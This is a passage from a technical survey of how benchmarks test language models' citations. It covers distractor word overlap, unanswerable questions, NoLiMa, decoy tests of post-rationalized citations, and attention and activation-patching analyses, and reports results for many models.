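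Instructions can also shift the balance between answering and declining, so judging a prompt requires testing it on questions both with and without the necessary evidence. When the researchers asked Phi3 mini to reason step by step, its accuracy on two-step questions rose from 3.1% to 42.7% when evidence was missing but fell from 79.8% to 53.8% when all the evidence was present.

Benchmark builders can also make a question unanswerable by changing the question and leaving the documents alone. For example, NeoQA altered a question about a journalist's doubts to ask what she questioned about the *cost* of the certification programme, which contradicts the articles. The length and topic of the documents stay the same, and the overlap changes by only a few words. Qwen2.5-32B declined to answer 38.6% of the questions that contradicted the articles and 26.7% of those that added a detail the articles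 could not confirm. When a question contradicts the articles, a good response might cite the article that shows this, so "cite nothing" is again too simple a rule.

### Related documents and plausible questions

*Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) tests newer models on a similar problem, whether they describe a research question as already studied when given a list of papers. For open questions, which no paper answers, it compared a list containing the closely related paper behind the question with a list of papers that only shared its topic. The related paper raised the share of hedged answers from 18% to 70% for the model Astra, and from 50% to 62% for Sonnet. Most of the other answers correctly called the question open. These results suggest that a close match makes models less willing to say that an answer is missing. They are only indirect evidence about citations, because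 the experiment measured what models said about earlier work.

A model can also answer from memory after a document is removed. When the list included the paper that answered a question, Astra always described the question as studied. When the researchers left that paper out, Astra still described the question as studied 45% of the time and hedged another 12%. For questions about real facts, no-evidence results therefore partly measure whether a model avoids answering from memory.

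The questions need to be plausible. The same researchers combined real scientific terms into questions that ranged from nonsense to plausible gaps in the literature. The share of answers that implied the topic had been studied before rose from 1% for nonsense questions to 7% for far-fetched ones and 19% for plausible ones. Strange questions are easy to decline, so a benchmark that relied on them would make models look more careful than they are. Questions taken from the answerable set don't have this problem.

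### Thresholds set on easy distractors

Easy distractors can also mislead people who use a benchmark to set up a checking system. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo and colleagues used a verifier that scores from 0 to 1 how likely a passage is to support a claim, and their system flags a citation for review if it scores at or below a threshold. They chose a threshold of 0.42 on QASA, where it caught 90% of the unsupported pairs, which combined an answer with another passage from the same paper.

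They then applied the threshold to 71 claims from SciFact that people had labelled as unsupported by the cited passage. Each passage was on the same topic as its claim but contradicted it. The threshold caught only about 26 of the 71 (37%, with a 95% confidence interval of 26% to 48%). Stricter thresholds helped less than expected. One that caught 98% of the QASA pairs caught 61% of the SciFact pairs. The verifier gave the QASA pairs an average score of 0.20 and the SciFact pairs 0.50.

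To catch 90% of the SciFact pairs, the researchers had to raise the threshold to 0.83. At that level, the system would flag about 46% of the citations in the AI-written answers they examined, up from roughly 2% to 6%. They describe the SciFact pairs as close to the hardest case and expect real citation errors to fall between the two sets.

The two datasets also differ in subject and in how people wrote the claims, so the drop from 90% to 37% may not come from the distractors alone. Even so, it is a strong reason not to test a system only on easy cases. The easy cases here were passages from the same paper, which many builders would have expected to be hard. But a paper has sections on its background, methods and results, so a random passage may have little to do with a particular answer. Measuring the overlap of such distractors is safer than assuming they are difficult.

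### When refusals hide retrieval failures

Unanswerable questions can distort a comparison if a system declines for the wrong reason. Banerjee and colleagues found this with QASPER-MP, their version of QASPER with several papers per question. They placed each paper among ten others and added a short cue to the question, such as an author's name. In one condition, the model read all 11 papers. In the other, it read only the three paragraphs that a dense retriever ranked highest. Another model graded each answer 0, 0.5 or 1. These are the average grades for GPT-5:

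| What GPT-5 read | All 50 questions | 38 answerable | 12 unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 11 papers | 0.480 | 0.605 | 0.083 |
| Three retrieved paragraphs | 0.460 | 0.500 | 0.333 |

Reading all the papers was clearly better on the answerable questions, but retrieval made up the difference on the 12 unanswerable ones, so the two conditions look almost equal overall. With retrieval, the search often missed the evidence and the model then declined to answer. Across the five models tested, retrieval led to refusals on 24% to 40% of the answerable questions, compared with 13% to 18% with the full papers. On the unanswerable questions, declining was correct. A version that added titles and abstracts to the retrieved paragraphs beat the full papers overall, with a score of 0.550, although it scored only 0.553 on the answerable questions.

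With 12 unanswerable questions, the difference between 0.083 and 0.333 is only three answers. But the researchers found the same pattern of refusals with three other models on 200 questions, and a further experiment supports their explanation. Using a larger collection of about 280 papers, they added each paper's title to its paragraphs before ranking them. The share of questions for which the search found all the evidence rose from 43.5% to 61.0%. All five models in that test then refused fewer answerable questions, with GPT-5's refusal rate falling from 27% to 20%.

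When the search misses the evidence, the model is right to decline to answer from the paragraphs it received. But if the question is labeled according to what the whole paper contains, the refusal is counted as the model's failure rather than the search's. Benchmarks that include a search step can avoid this by recording, for each question, whether the evidence reached the model. They can then count a refusal as a search failure if the evidence was missing and as a model failure if it was present.

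## Rewriting text to remove shared words

Besides changing the distractors, benchmark builders can rewrite the evidence to state the same fact in words the question doesn't use. Rewording the question takes less work, but it changes the question's overlap with every document, so they also have to rescore the distractors.

### One item, step by step

This example uses a simpler coup question, "When was the coup attempt in Kinshasa", with the answer "28 March 2004". The evidence document is "A coup attempt took place in Kinshasa on 28 March 2004". The distractors are "A coup trial opened in central Kinshasa on 9 June 2005" and "The president of the DR Congo left the capital in 2006".

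A first rewrite of the evidence might be "Soldiers tried to seize power in the Congolese capital on 28 March 2004". The writer then checks that it still supports the answer, preferably by asking someone who hasn't seen the original. This draft fails because "the Congolese capital" could also mean Brazzaville, the capital of the neighbouring Republic of the Congo. "Soldiers tried to seize power in Kinshasa on 28 March 2004" passes and is the same length as the original.

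The builder then recomputes the overlap with the question. Its content words are "coup", "attempt" and "Kinshasa".

| Document | All question words | Content words |
|---|---|---|
| Original evidence | 4/7 | 3/3 |
| First draft ("the Congolese capital") | 2/7 | 0/3 |
| Final version ("Kinshasa") | 2/7 | 1/3 |
| Distractor: coup trial | 3/7 | 2/3 |
| Distractor: president | 2/7 | 0/3 |

The distractors' average overlap on content words is 1/3, so the rewrite reduces the gap between the evidence and the distractors from 0.67 to zero. With all words counted, the gap falls from 0.21 to −0.07. The final version still contains "Kinshasa", but so does one of the distractors. A rewrite only has to reduce the evidence's overlap to the distractors' level, and trying to remove all overlap can damage the support, as happened in the first draft.

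The last step is to rerun the baselines. Ranking documents by the words they share with the question put the original evidence first, but now puts the coup trial first. Ranking by the answer's words still puts the evidence first, because only that document contains the date. Adding the distractor "A trade fair opened in Kinshasa on 28 March 2004" can fix this. It shares exactly as many words with the question and the answer as the rewritten evidence does, so the two differ only in meaning. A dense retriever may still rank the evidence first, since seizing power is close in meaning to a coup. If dense retrievers, strong models and human readers all miss the evidence, the rewrite is probably too obscure.

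### Keeping both versions

A low score on rewritten items alone could mean that the questions were already hard. Testing each model on the original and rewritten versions of the same items keeps the question, the answer, the distractors and the model's background knowledge the same. If a rewrite fails the support check and nobody can fix it, the builder should drop the original too, so that both sets contain the same questions.

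Filtered recall, which counts only the questions a model answered correctly, can cover different questions before and after rewriting. If a model answers 90 of 100 original questions correctly but only 70 of the rewritten ones, the second score probably leaves out the hardest questions. Counting only the questions that the model answered correctly in both versions avoids this.

A third version helps separate the effect of removing shared words from the effect of editing. "On 28 March 2004, Kinshasa saw a coup attempt" changes the sentence but keeps all three content words. If citations get worse for this version too, removing shared words doesn't fully explain the decline.

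### NoLiMa

*NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) adapts an older kind of test, in which a model has to find one relevant sentence (the needle) in a long irrelevant text (the haystack), so that the needle and the question share few words. One needle is "Actually, Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House", and the question is "Which character has been to Dresden?" The answer is Yuki, because the opera house is in Dresden. The needle and the question share only the word "to". A harder question about the same needle asks who has been to the state of Saxony, which also requires knowing that Dresden is in Saxony.

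The test has 58 pairs of questions and needles. The researchers chose links that models could easily make in a short text, and gave the characters random names absent from the haystacks. They assembled the haystacks from short pieces of ten books and placed each needle at 26 positions in each of five haystacks, which gives 7,540 trials for each text length.

They also removed accidental clues from the books. For each question's keyword, they used an embedding model to find the 20 most similar words in the haystack, and deleted sentences containing any that were too close. Llama 3.3 70B then processed the text in pieces of about 250 tokens and flagged any that might answer a question. One of the researchers reviewed the flagged passages, and they repeated the process until nothing was left to remove. To check the filter, they put each needle into 100 random pieces of text. Llama answered correctly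 99.8% of the time, which is good evidence that the needles support their answers for a reader with the necessary knowledge.

Modarressi and colleagues compared NoLiMa's question overlap with that of other long-text benchmarks. They call their measure ROUGE precision, but it is the same as ROUGE-1 recall for the question.

| Benchmark | Question words found in the relevant text |
|---|---|
| ∞Bench, questions on long documents | 0.966 |
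| Original needle test | 0.905 |
| RULER, question answering | 0.809 |
| HELMET, questions with retrieved documents | 0.689 |
| RULER, single needle | 0.571 |
| BABILong | 0.553 |
| NoLiMa | 0.069 |

The figure for ∞Bench is high partly because the researchers compared the question with an entire, very long document. The table also has no scores for irrelevant text, so it does not give an overlap gap.

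GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 99.3% in short texts to 69.7% at 32,000 tokens, and 10 of the 12 models fell below half their short-text scores. The short-text scores are slightly inflated because they use each pair's best result from three lengths. All 12 models are from 2024 or earlier.

As texts get longer, scores fall less on tests with more word overlap. In *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), the small model Qwen2.5-7B fell from 36.7% at 4,000 tokens to 17.2% at 32,000 on NoLiMa, and from 86.4% to 77.0% on a question-answering task from RULER. This comparison cannot isolate the effect of shared words, because the two tests have different questions and only NoLiMa depends on links such as the one between an opera house and its city. In more direct tests on NoLiMa, Modarressi and colleagues found that literal matches made the task much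 easier, and that accuracy dropped severely when the matching words were in distractors.

### Adding citations to NoLiMa

NoLiMa scores only the answer, so a lucky guess counts as a success. Banerjee and colleagues numbered the lines of the haystack and asked models to cite every line they based their answer on. They used two of NoLiMa's facts, that a character is lactose intolerant and that a character is vegan, each in two wordings and at four positions. This gives 16 trials for each text length and question type, so one trial changes the score by about 6 percentage points.

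They compared this test with their synthetic one, in which the question about a smart wearable needs two facts scattered among unrelated sentences. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash answered at least 98% of the synthetic questions correctly at every length up to a million characters. On the NoLiMa version, these were the shares of trials at a million characters in which models gave the right answer and cited the right evidence:

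| Model | One-hop questions | Two-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 93% |
| GPT-5 | 94% | 81% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81% | 62% |

One-hop questions ask, for example, who cannot eat fish-based meals, and two-hop questions who cannot eat Brandade.

Besides the distractors' different vocabulary, the wording of the questions probably helped models on the synthetic test. For example, the question "Which smart wearable was launched by a company based in Mumbai?" has six content words. One evidence sentence repeats "smart", "wearable" and "launched", and the other repeats "based" and "Mumbai". Only one of the eight distractors printed with this example contains any of the six.

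Rerunning the retrievers on NoLiMa shows that shared words help little there. Banerjee and colleagues recorded how far down a ranking one must go to find all the evidence in every trial. The million-character text had 5,671 lines.

| Ranking method | Lines needed, one needle | Lines needed, two needles |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 307 | 1,061 |
| Embedding model | 104 | 920 |
| Reranker | 1 | 149 |

The reranker, Qwen3-Reranker-8B, is trained to judge how relevant a passage is to a query. It ranked the single needle first at every text length, so the link between needle and question is not obscure, even though BM25 mostly misses it. These figures come from each method's worst trial, and a typical needle would rank higher.

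### Which of two needles do models cite?

A single needle is incomplete evidence for a two-hop question. "Stuart has been vegan for years" does not establish that Stuart cannot eat Brandade unless the reader knows what Brandade is. Banerjee and colleagues therefore call it anchor evidence, and built a version with a second needle that supplies the missing fact. The overlap differs between the two:

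- The primary needle, such as "Then Stuart mentioned that he has been vegan for years", contains the answer but no content word from the question.
- The secondary needle has the form "Then [name] mentioned that Brandade is a fish-based dish made with salted cod". It repeats the question's rarest word.

For the other fact, the secondary needle repeats "cappuccino" in the same way. This table shows how often models cited each needle.

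| Model | Primary needle | Secondary needle |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| GPT-5 | 95.1% | 98.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | 78.5% | 85.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.4% | 80.8% |
| o3-mini | 54.9% | 88.4% |
| GPT-4o | 71.3% | 20.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.6% | 21.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.1% | 29.4% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 11.8% | 6.5% |

GPT-4o can have cited both needles in at most 20.9% of trials, while GPT-5 must have cited both in at least 93.7%.

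A model that cites whatever repeats the question's words would cite the secondary needle more often, as o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash did. A model that cites whatever contains the answer would favour the primary needle, as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. Overlap can account for both patterns only if some models follow the question's words and others the answer's, and that explanation would fit any result. Both needle templates also have a placeholder for a character's name. If the same name fills both, the secondary needle contains the answer as well as the question's keyword, which makes GPT-4o's low citation rate for it even harder to explain by overlap.

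GPT-4o may instead have left out the secondary needle because it states common knowledge. A model that already knows that cappuccino contains milk does not need a source for it. Banerjee and colleagues also tested false secondary needles, such as one claiming that black coffee is brewed in steamed milk. No model could supply that claim from memory, so if models omit facts they already know, they should cite the false needles more often than the true ones. On average, they cited the false needles 4.6 points less often. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because the average covers all the models and includes trials with wrong answers, which were more common with false needles. Citation rates for each model on correctly answered trials would be a better test.

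### DATE-LM's counterfactual facts

Altering text can also reduce overlap in contributive attribution. Jiao and colleagues did this in DATE-LM to remove the advantage that shared words had given BM25 in earlier tests.

They built their alternative from a set of simple facts. They chose 20 names or terms, and in half of the training examples for each, they replaced the correct answer with the same wrong one. In one altered example, Caciocavallo, an Italian cheese, was created in Canada. They added 3,000 unrelated facts, for a total of 5,473 examples, and trained models on them. Some models also gave the wrong answer to new questions, such as saying that Pietro Ferrero's life ended in Canada. The researchers kept the questions where a model made this error in all five runs. The task is to find the altered examples that caused the error.

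The table shows the share of supporting examples that each method ranked in its top 50, on the older FTRACE dataset and on the counterfactual dataset. "Best attribution method" gives the highest score among the methods that estimate a training example's influence on the model.

| Model | FTRACE: BM25 | FTRACE: best attribution method | Counterfactual: BM25 | Counterfactual: best attribution method |
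|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.780 | 0.226 | 0.305 | 0.500 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.858 | 0.165 | 0.236 | 0.584 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.866 | 0.257 | 0.313 | 0.626 |

The order reverses, as expected if BM25 had relied on shared words. But the two datasets contain different items, and at least one other difference between them lowers BM25's score. Each FTRACE question has ten supporting examples, which can all fit in the top 50. The counterfactual set has about 2,473 examples on the 20 chosen terms, half of them altered, which gives roughly 62 altered examples per term. If all 62 count as support, even a perfect ranking would put only about 80% of them in the top 50. The attribution methods also did far better on the new set, which the loss of shared words alone would not explain.

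The replacement also leaves some overlap. The altered sentence about cheese and the model's false statement about Pietro Ferrero both contain "Canada". BM25's mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if a supporting example always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second, was 0.850 for Llama-3.1-8B on FTRACE and 0.826 on the counterfactual set. BM25 therefore still ranked one supporting example near the top, but it missed most of the others.

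A retraining experiment gives stronger evidence that the older labels are a poor measure of which examples matter to the model. On FTRACE with Llama-3.1-8B, BM25 found 87% of the labelled examples, while an attribution method called LESS found only 4%. Jiao and colleagues then deleted each method's top ten examples and retrained the model. It gave the correct facts 39% of the time without BM25's picks, but only 29% without those of LESS. LESS had found examples that mattered more to the model despite its much lower score, though BM25's picks may still have been good corroboration.

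### What else rewriting changes

Rewriting an item to remove shared words can make it harder by requiring more knowledge. NoLiMa shows this effect separately from overlap because it asks one-hop and two-hop questions about the same needle. In Banerjee and colleagues' single-needle trials with 100,000 characters of text, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 100% of the one-hop questions correctly and 50% of the two-hop questions. GLM-5.2 fell from 100% to 31%, and GPT-5 from 100% to 88%. Overlap cannot explain these drops, because neither type of question shares content words with the needle. If a benchmark builder had replaced a question that repeats the evidence with a two-hop question, such as the one about Brandade, the same drop would have looked like proof that the model depended on shared words.

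Not every failure on NoLiMa comes from missing knowledge, however. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation* tests a method that adjusts how a model represents the positions of words. The method raised Qwen2.5-7B's score at 4,000 tokens from 36.7% to 56.5%. It adds no facts about food or opera houses, so in those extra 20% of trials the model must already have had the knowledge but originally failed to find or use the needle.

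Relying on outside knowledge is a particular problem for attribution benchmarks, because their labels should include everything a reader needs to verify the answer. A reader who doesn't know where the Semper Opera House is cannot verify from the needle that Yuki has been to Dresden. The builder can add a document that gives the location, but that document repeats the question's keyword, "Dresden". The same thing happened when Banerjee and colleagues added a needle explaining Brandade. Some document in a complete chain of evidence has to connect to the question, and if the question uses a name with no synonym, that document will normally repeat it. The builder can then include the same name in some distractors, as with "Kinshasa" in the example above.

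Rewriting may also subtly weaken the support. For example, being vegan does not, strictly speaking, mean that someone "cannot" eat fish, since vegans avoid fish by choice. Most readers would accept the inference, but a strict annotator or verifier might reject it and mark a correct citation as unsupported. If annotators judged the original and rewritten versions separately, without knowing which was which, the results would show whether they accept both equally often.

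Rewriting can introduce a new shortcut if it leaves the text awkward or distinctive. A sentence about a vegan guest is out of place in a novel, so a model might pick it out without connecting it to the question. In an ordinary benchmark, if a language model rewrites only the evidence documents, their style could distinguish them from the distractors. Rewriting the distractors with the same model and instructions reduces this risk.

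Small changes unrelated to overlap can also affect retrieval. Banerjee and colleagues changed "he has been vegan for years" to "being vegan for years", and the sentence's embedding became slightly more similar to the question's for most of the names they tried. Changing only the character's name also altered the similarity. Averaging results over several rewrites of each item would keep any single phrasing from deciding the outcome.

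Replacing the names in an item, as BoolQ-M does, addresses memorisation but, unlike rewording, leaves the word overlap almost unchanged. To prevent both memorisation and word matching, a benchmark builder has to replace the names and then reword the text around them. No model could have learned facts about invented names, so the rewording can't use links like the one between the Semper Opera House and Dresden. It has to rely on ordinary vocabulary, such as "tried to seize power" for "coup attempt".

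## Testing whether a model relies on shared words

To test whether a particular model relies on shared words, a researcher needs documents in which one passage contains the answer's words and a different passage supports the answer. The researcher then counts how often the model cites the passage with the shared words. Rewriting a benchmark, by contrast, changes what a word-matching program could score on it.

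### Three ways to separate words from support

The shorter coup question is "When was the coup attempt in Kinshasa". The evidence document gives the answer, 28 March 2004, and one distractor reports that a coup trial opened in Kinshasa on 9 June 2005.

The simplest edit replaces a distractor with a decoy, which is a document that contains the answer's words but does not support the answer. An example is "A trade fair opened in Kinshasa on 28 March 2004". Replacing a distractor keeps the number of documents the same.

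A researcher can also paraphrase the answer inside the evidence and leave everything else unchanged. Dates and names are hard to paraphrase. "28 March 2004" can become "the last Sunday of March 2004", but a model then needs a calendar to match the two. Descriptions are easier. For example, "a ransomware attack" can become "criminals encrypted the files and demanded money".

The third edit swaps the two dates, which moves the original answer to another document. The documents now date the coup attempt to 9 June 2005 and the opening of the trial to 28 March 2004, so the correct answer changes but the evidence document does not. *RAG-Stress* (2026), which tests answers rather than citations, offers a good pattern for such swaps. Its original and edited passages differ only in the assertion that contains the answer, and for open questions the replacement is a name or term of the same type. It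 also varies whether the answer comes near the beginning, middle or end of the text.

| Edit | What the model does | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Decoy added | Cites only the evidence | The extra copy of the answer's words did not attract a citation |
| Decoy added | Cites the evidence and the decoy | The words attracted a citation; recall is unchanged but precision falls |
| Decoy added | Cites only the decoy | The words outweighed the support |
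| Answer paraphrased | Same answer, still cites the evidence | The model does not need the exact words |
| Answer paraphrased | Same answer, no longer cites the evidence | The model may rely on the words, or the paraphrase may be too obscure |
| Dates swapped | New date, cites the evidence | Answer and citation both follow the documents |
| Dates swapped | Old date, cites the trial | The answer probably comes from memory and the citation follows its words |
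| Dates swapped | Old date, cites the coup attempt | The answer probably comes from memory and the citation follows the topic |

A benchmark that reports only recall would not detect the second outcome. For the first two edits, it makes sense to compare citations only where the model's answer stays the same, because a new answer may need different evidence.

### The decoy test on Command-R+

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, used decoys to test whether a model cites documents it did not use. They call a citation faithful if the document supports the claim and had a causal effect on it. They are concerned about *post-rationalization*, in which a model answers from memory and then searches for a document that fits, perhaps by matching words. A model that can name Germany's capital from memory might cite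 a page about Berlin's nightlife because the page contains "Berlin". If it happens to cite a page that names the capital, its output looks exactly as it would if it had used the page.

Researchers tested Command-R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer with citations. The questions came from NaturalQuestions, a set of real user questions answered by Wikipedia pages, and the model received five passages for each. After the model answered, the researchers took a statement it had cited a source for and added it to the end of a different document. The median statement was four tokens long. They then ran the model again and checked whether it cited the altered document for the same statement.

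| Where the researchers added the words | Tests | Statement reappeared | Model cited the altered document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random document from another question | 1,344 | 936 | 116 (12%) |
| Document the model judged relevant but did not cite | 702 | 476 | 273 (57%) |
| Document the model cited for another statement | 829 | 525 | 290 (55%) |

The percentages cover only tests in which the original statement reappeared. In one of the random cases, the question was who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*. The model cited a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, to which the researchers had added "Carl Weathers".

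Sharing words with the answer can therefore make the model more likely to cite a document, but other factors also matter. If the model had only matched words, it would have cited relevant and random documents at the same rate, but the rate was almost five times as high for relevant documents. Document position may explain part of this difference, because each random document was added sixth, at the end of the list, while the others kept their original places.

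Adding words to a relevant document may also make it partly support the statement. For example, a passage about the character Apollo Creed that ends with "Carl Weathers" suggests who played the part. Wallat and colleagues checked this by giving the model only the altered document. The model produced the statement again in 14% to 21% of the cases where it had cited that document, compared with roughly 30% to 40% when it had the originally cited documents. They conclude that most of the altered documents do not contain the statement. That seems right, but the test is noisy, because the model failed to reproduce the statement more than half the time even with the original sources.

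The paper's abstract says that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, which is a stronger claim than the experiment supports. The figure is the share of altered documents that the model cited, not the share of its ordinary citations that are unfaithful. In the *Rocky* example, the model kept its two original citations and added the Nixon passage, so nothing suggests that it had ignored the first two. The test also doesn't establish that the answer came from memory. A model could take "Carl Weathers" from the first document and then cite every document that contains the name. It would still be matching citations to an answer it already had, but that answer would have come from the sources.

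### Adding a control

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with two improvements. They required exactly one citation per sentence, so a decoy could win a citation only by displacing the original one. They also measured how often the model cited the same passage when it did not contain the added words:

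attributable rate = P(cites passage | words added) − P(cites passage | words not added)

The added text was the run of four consecutive words in the model's sentence with the most characters. These are the attributable rates in per cent:

| Dataset | Words added to a retrieved but uncited passage | Words added to a passage from another question |
|---|---|---|
| NaturalQuestions | 14.0 | 10.8 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 4.4 |
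| HAGRID | 14.8 | 7.6 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 2.1 |

On NaturalQuestions, adding the words to an unrelated passage was nearly as effective. The model moved its citation to that passage for 40 of 371 sentences, although the passage it originally cited was still available. Without the added words, it never did. This is better evidence of word matching than the 57% rate for Command-R+, even though the rate here is much lower.

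The control matters most when the altered passage is one that the model already cites for another sentence. Khan and Bhuyan chose 69 such passages on NaturalQuestions, so the model cited all of them somewhere in its answer without the added words. It cited 58 of them (84%) with the words added, but this rate doesn't show that the model followed the words, since it was no higher than the rate without them. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations for the sentence in question, the rate attributable to the added words was 13%.

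They also tested three models that other researchers had trained from the same base model, using reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. Their rates on NaturalQuestions were between 12.8% and 14.7%, so this training had no clear effect there. Rates differed more between datasets than between models, so a rate measured on one dataset is not a fixed property of a model.

Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge another reading of their results. The prompt told the model to answer from the passages, and the altered passage does contain the words after the edit. In their main example, the model first cites an article about Heath Ledger for the claim that he played the Joker. After the edit, it instead cites a plot summary of a Batman cartoon that now ends with "Heath Ledger plays the". The summary mentions the Joker, so a generous reader might infer the claim from it. Adding a complete sentence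 about something else, such as the one about the trade fair, would make that inference less plausible.

The rates may also understate how much the model relies on shared words. In both experiments, the original evidence stayed unchanged and normally still contained the answer's words, so a program that only matched words could score the evidence and the decoy equally and keep its first choice. Adding a decoy and also paraphrasing the answer in the evidence would break the tie. A model that judges support should then cite the evidence, while one that matches the answer's words should cite the decoy.

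### Other reasons for citations to change

Citations can change even when the input does not. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *CITECHOICE*, studied which of two supporting web pages a model cites. When they had GPT-5.4 regenerate 120 answers from identical inputs, whether it cited a particular page changed in 15% of cases. This can inflate the result of a decoy test. If a researcher adds words to documents the model did not cite the first time, the model will cite some of them on a second run by chance. Khan and Bhuyan avoided the problem by always having the model choose its most likely next token. Where that is impossible, the researcher should run both versions several times and subtract the citation rate for the unedited version from the rate for the edited one.

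Layout and order can also shift citations. In Selvam and Ghosh's main experiment, a page with headings and lists received 0.5 more citations per answer than a version with the same facts in continuous prose. Placing a page above its competitor made the model 7.9 percentage points more likely to cite it, but the effect was zero in a second set of pages. In *What Gets Cited*, Vishwakarma, Kumar and Jamidar (2026) ran 252,000 trials on six models, with two documents in each trial, and found that relevance to the topic and position in the list had the most influence on which document a model cited first. A decoy should therefore have the same format as the evidence and come before it in half of the trials.

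Tests that remove or paraphrase the answer need a control for the effect of editing itself. In *Answer Presence Drives RAG Rewriting Gains*, Li, Hua and colleagues (2026) replaced the answer in a rewritten text with a placeholder and, for comparison, replaced a random stretch of the same length. Removing the answer lowered the models' answer F1 by 28 to 64 points more than the random edit did. They measured answers, but the same comparison would work for citations if the answer were paraphrased in one copy of the evidence and an unrelated phrase of the same length in another.

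Their results also suggest that simply blanking out the answer is unreliable, because the choice of placeholder could reverse the conclusion. On one dataset, the score with the usual mask placeholder was 4.1 points higher than with the original documents, while the scores with four other placeholders were 3.3 to 7.8 points lower. A paraphrase avoids this problem and keeps the support in the document.

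### Citations read from attention

Researchers can also look inside a model instead of editing its documents. As a model writes each token, each of its attention heads distributes a total weight of 1 over that token and the ones before it. Buchmann and Gurevych used these weights to choose citations. For an answer r, a document s and an attention head d, the score is:

score_d(r, s) = (1 / |r|) × Σᵢ Σⱼ attention_d(rᵢ, sⱼ)

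Here |r| is the number of tokens in the answer, and the sums run over the answer's tokens rᵢ and the document's tokens sⱼ. If the two tokens of an answer have weights of 0.30 and 0.10 on document 4, that document scores 0.20 for this head.

The simplest way to combine the heads is to average them equally. The researchers also tried keeping only the 16 or 32 heads that best identified evidence in training examples. A third method learned a weight for each head, so that a document's score would reflect how much removing the document changed the probability of the model's output. The table gives filtered recall in per cent, for which random picks would get 10%.

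| Model | RepliQA, equal weights | BoolQ-M, equal weights | BoolQ-M, selected heads | BoolQ-M, learned weights | BoolQ-M, generated citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 99.8 | 93.0 | 99.8 | 89.0 | 44.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 | 89.6 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.9 | 36.1 | 95.4 | 98.2 | 98.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 99.7 | 46.1 | 69.1 | 70.0 | 96.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.8 | 38.0 | 44.1 | 94.4 | 99.8 |
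| Qwen3-32B | 99.0 | 15.0 | 61.6 | 79.6 | 99.9 |

With equal weights, attention finds the evidence almost perfectly in RepliQA, where the evidence contains the answer verbatim. It often does much worse in BoolQ-M, where the answer is only "yes" or "no". For Qwen3-32B, recall drops from 99.0% on RepliQA to 15.0% on BoolQ-M, which is not far above chance. The model's written citations score 99.8% and 99.9% on the same two benchmarks.

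A likely explanation is that a model has to attend to the place where a phrase occurs in order to copy it, whereas "yes" has no such place. The attention score also excludes the separate step after the answer in which the model writes its citation, drawing on the question and anything it has worked out so far. The score of 15.0% measures how well attention averaged over all heads at the answer's tokens identifies the evidence, so we can infer little from it about what Qwen3-32B can cite. Replacing the average with learned weights raises recall to 79.6%, which shows that some heads carry much more information than the average even at those tokens.

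Qwen3-32B also writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the researchers masked this text when they computed attention because it made the attention-based citations worse. The model may have reached "yes" during its reasoning and then needed little further information from the documents. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Llama-3.3-70B scored only 36.1% without writing out its reasoning first.

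The generated citations show that most of these models can find evidence without the answer's words, although the equal-weight scores alone might suggest otherwise. The citations do not show that the models judge whether a paragraph supports the answer, because the question's subject is enough to identify the right paragraph in BoolQ-M.

### How one model decides to cite

*How Do LLMs Cite?* uses activation patching to examine the citing step itself. The researchers took their paired runs of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one with a relevant document and one with a distractor, and copied the output of one internal component from one run into the other. They then measured how this changed the model's choice after the answer between an opening square bracket, which would begin a citation, and a full stop, which would end the sentence without one.

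patching score = (patched − distractor) / (relevant − distractor)

Each term is the model's preference for the bracket over the full stop. If the preference is +4 with the relevant document, −2 with the distractor and +1 after patching, the score is 3/6, so the component restores half the difference.

In one example, the document states that Kampala is the capital of Uganda and the question asks for Uganda's capital. An early layer processes "Uganda" in the document, and the model then links it to "Uganda" in the question. Changing the internal representation of "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or break the citation, although the question's text was the same in both runs. Many components in the middle layers then contribute to the citation. Corrupting a single attention head could remove more than 60% of the tendency to cite, but no head could produce a citation on its own.

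The researchers had expected that if citations depended on using the document, the model's representation of the answer would be central, but it was not among the most decisive factors. They conclude that citing relies heavily on shallow cues, above all on whether the document and the question name the same entity. This cue is a form of overlap between the document and the question, whereas the decoy tests examine overlap with the answer.

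The components do affect citations. Multiplying the outputs of citation-promoting components by 1.2 restored more than 90% of missing citations, and multiplying the outputs of others by 0.6 removed 9 of 13 false ones. Results were much weaker on HotpotQA, whose questions need several documents. Strengthening the same components raised the share of answers citing exactly the right documents from 0.1% to 2.4%.

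Another study of model internals, *FACTUM* (2026), uses four scores to detect false citations in long answers. It reports that strong activity in the feed-forward layers, which earlier work had associated with relying too much on memory, helps a model cite correctly. Drawing on memory is therefore not in itself a sign of a bad citation.

*How Do LLMs Cite?* covers one fairly small model from 2024, and the patching used only single-document prompts whose questions share one template. Patching identifies components that matter but not the connections between them. The researchers also did not trace how the model produced its answers, so they could not test directly whether answering and citing use the same components.

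The choice of distractors also limits the main conclusion. The name alone was usually enough to rule out the distractor, so the model may use names when they suffice and check the rest of the text when they do not. Repeating the experiment with a distractor such as "Kenya is a neighbour of Uganda" would test this, because both documents would name Uganda but only one would give its capital.

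## Checking the scorer and the gold labels for the same bias

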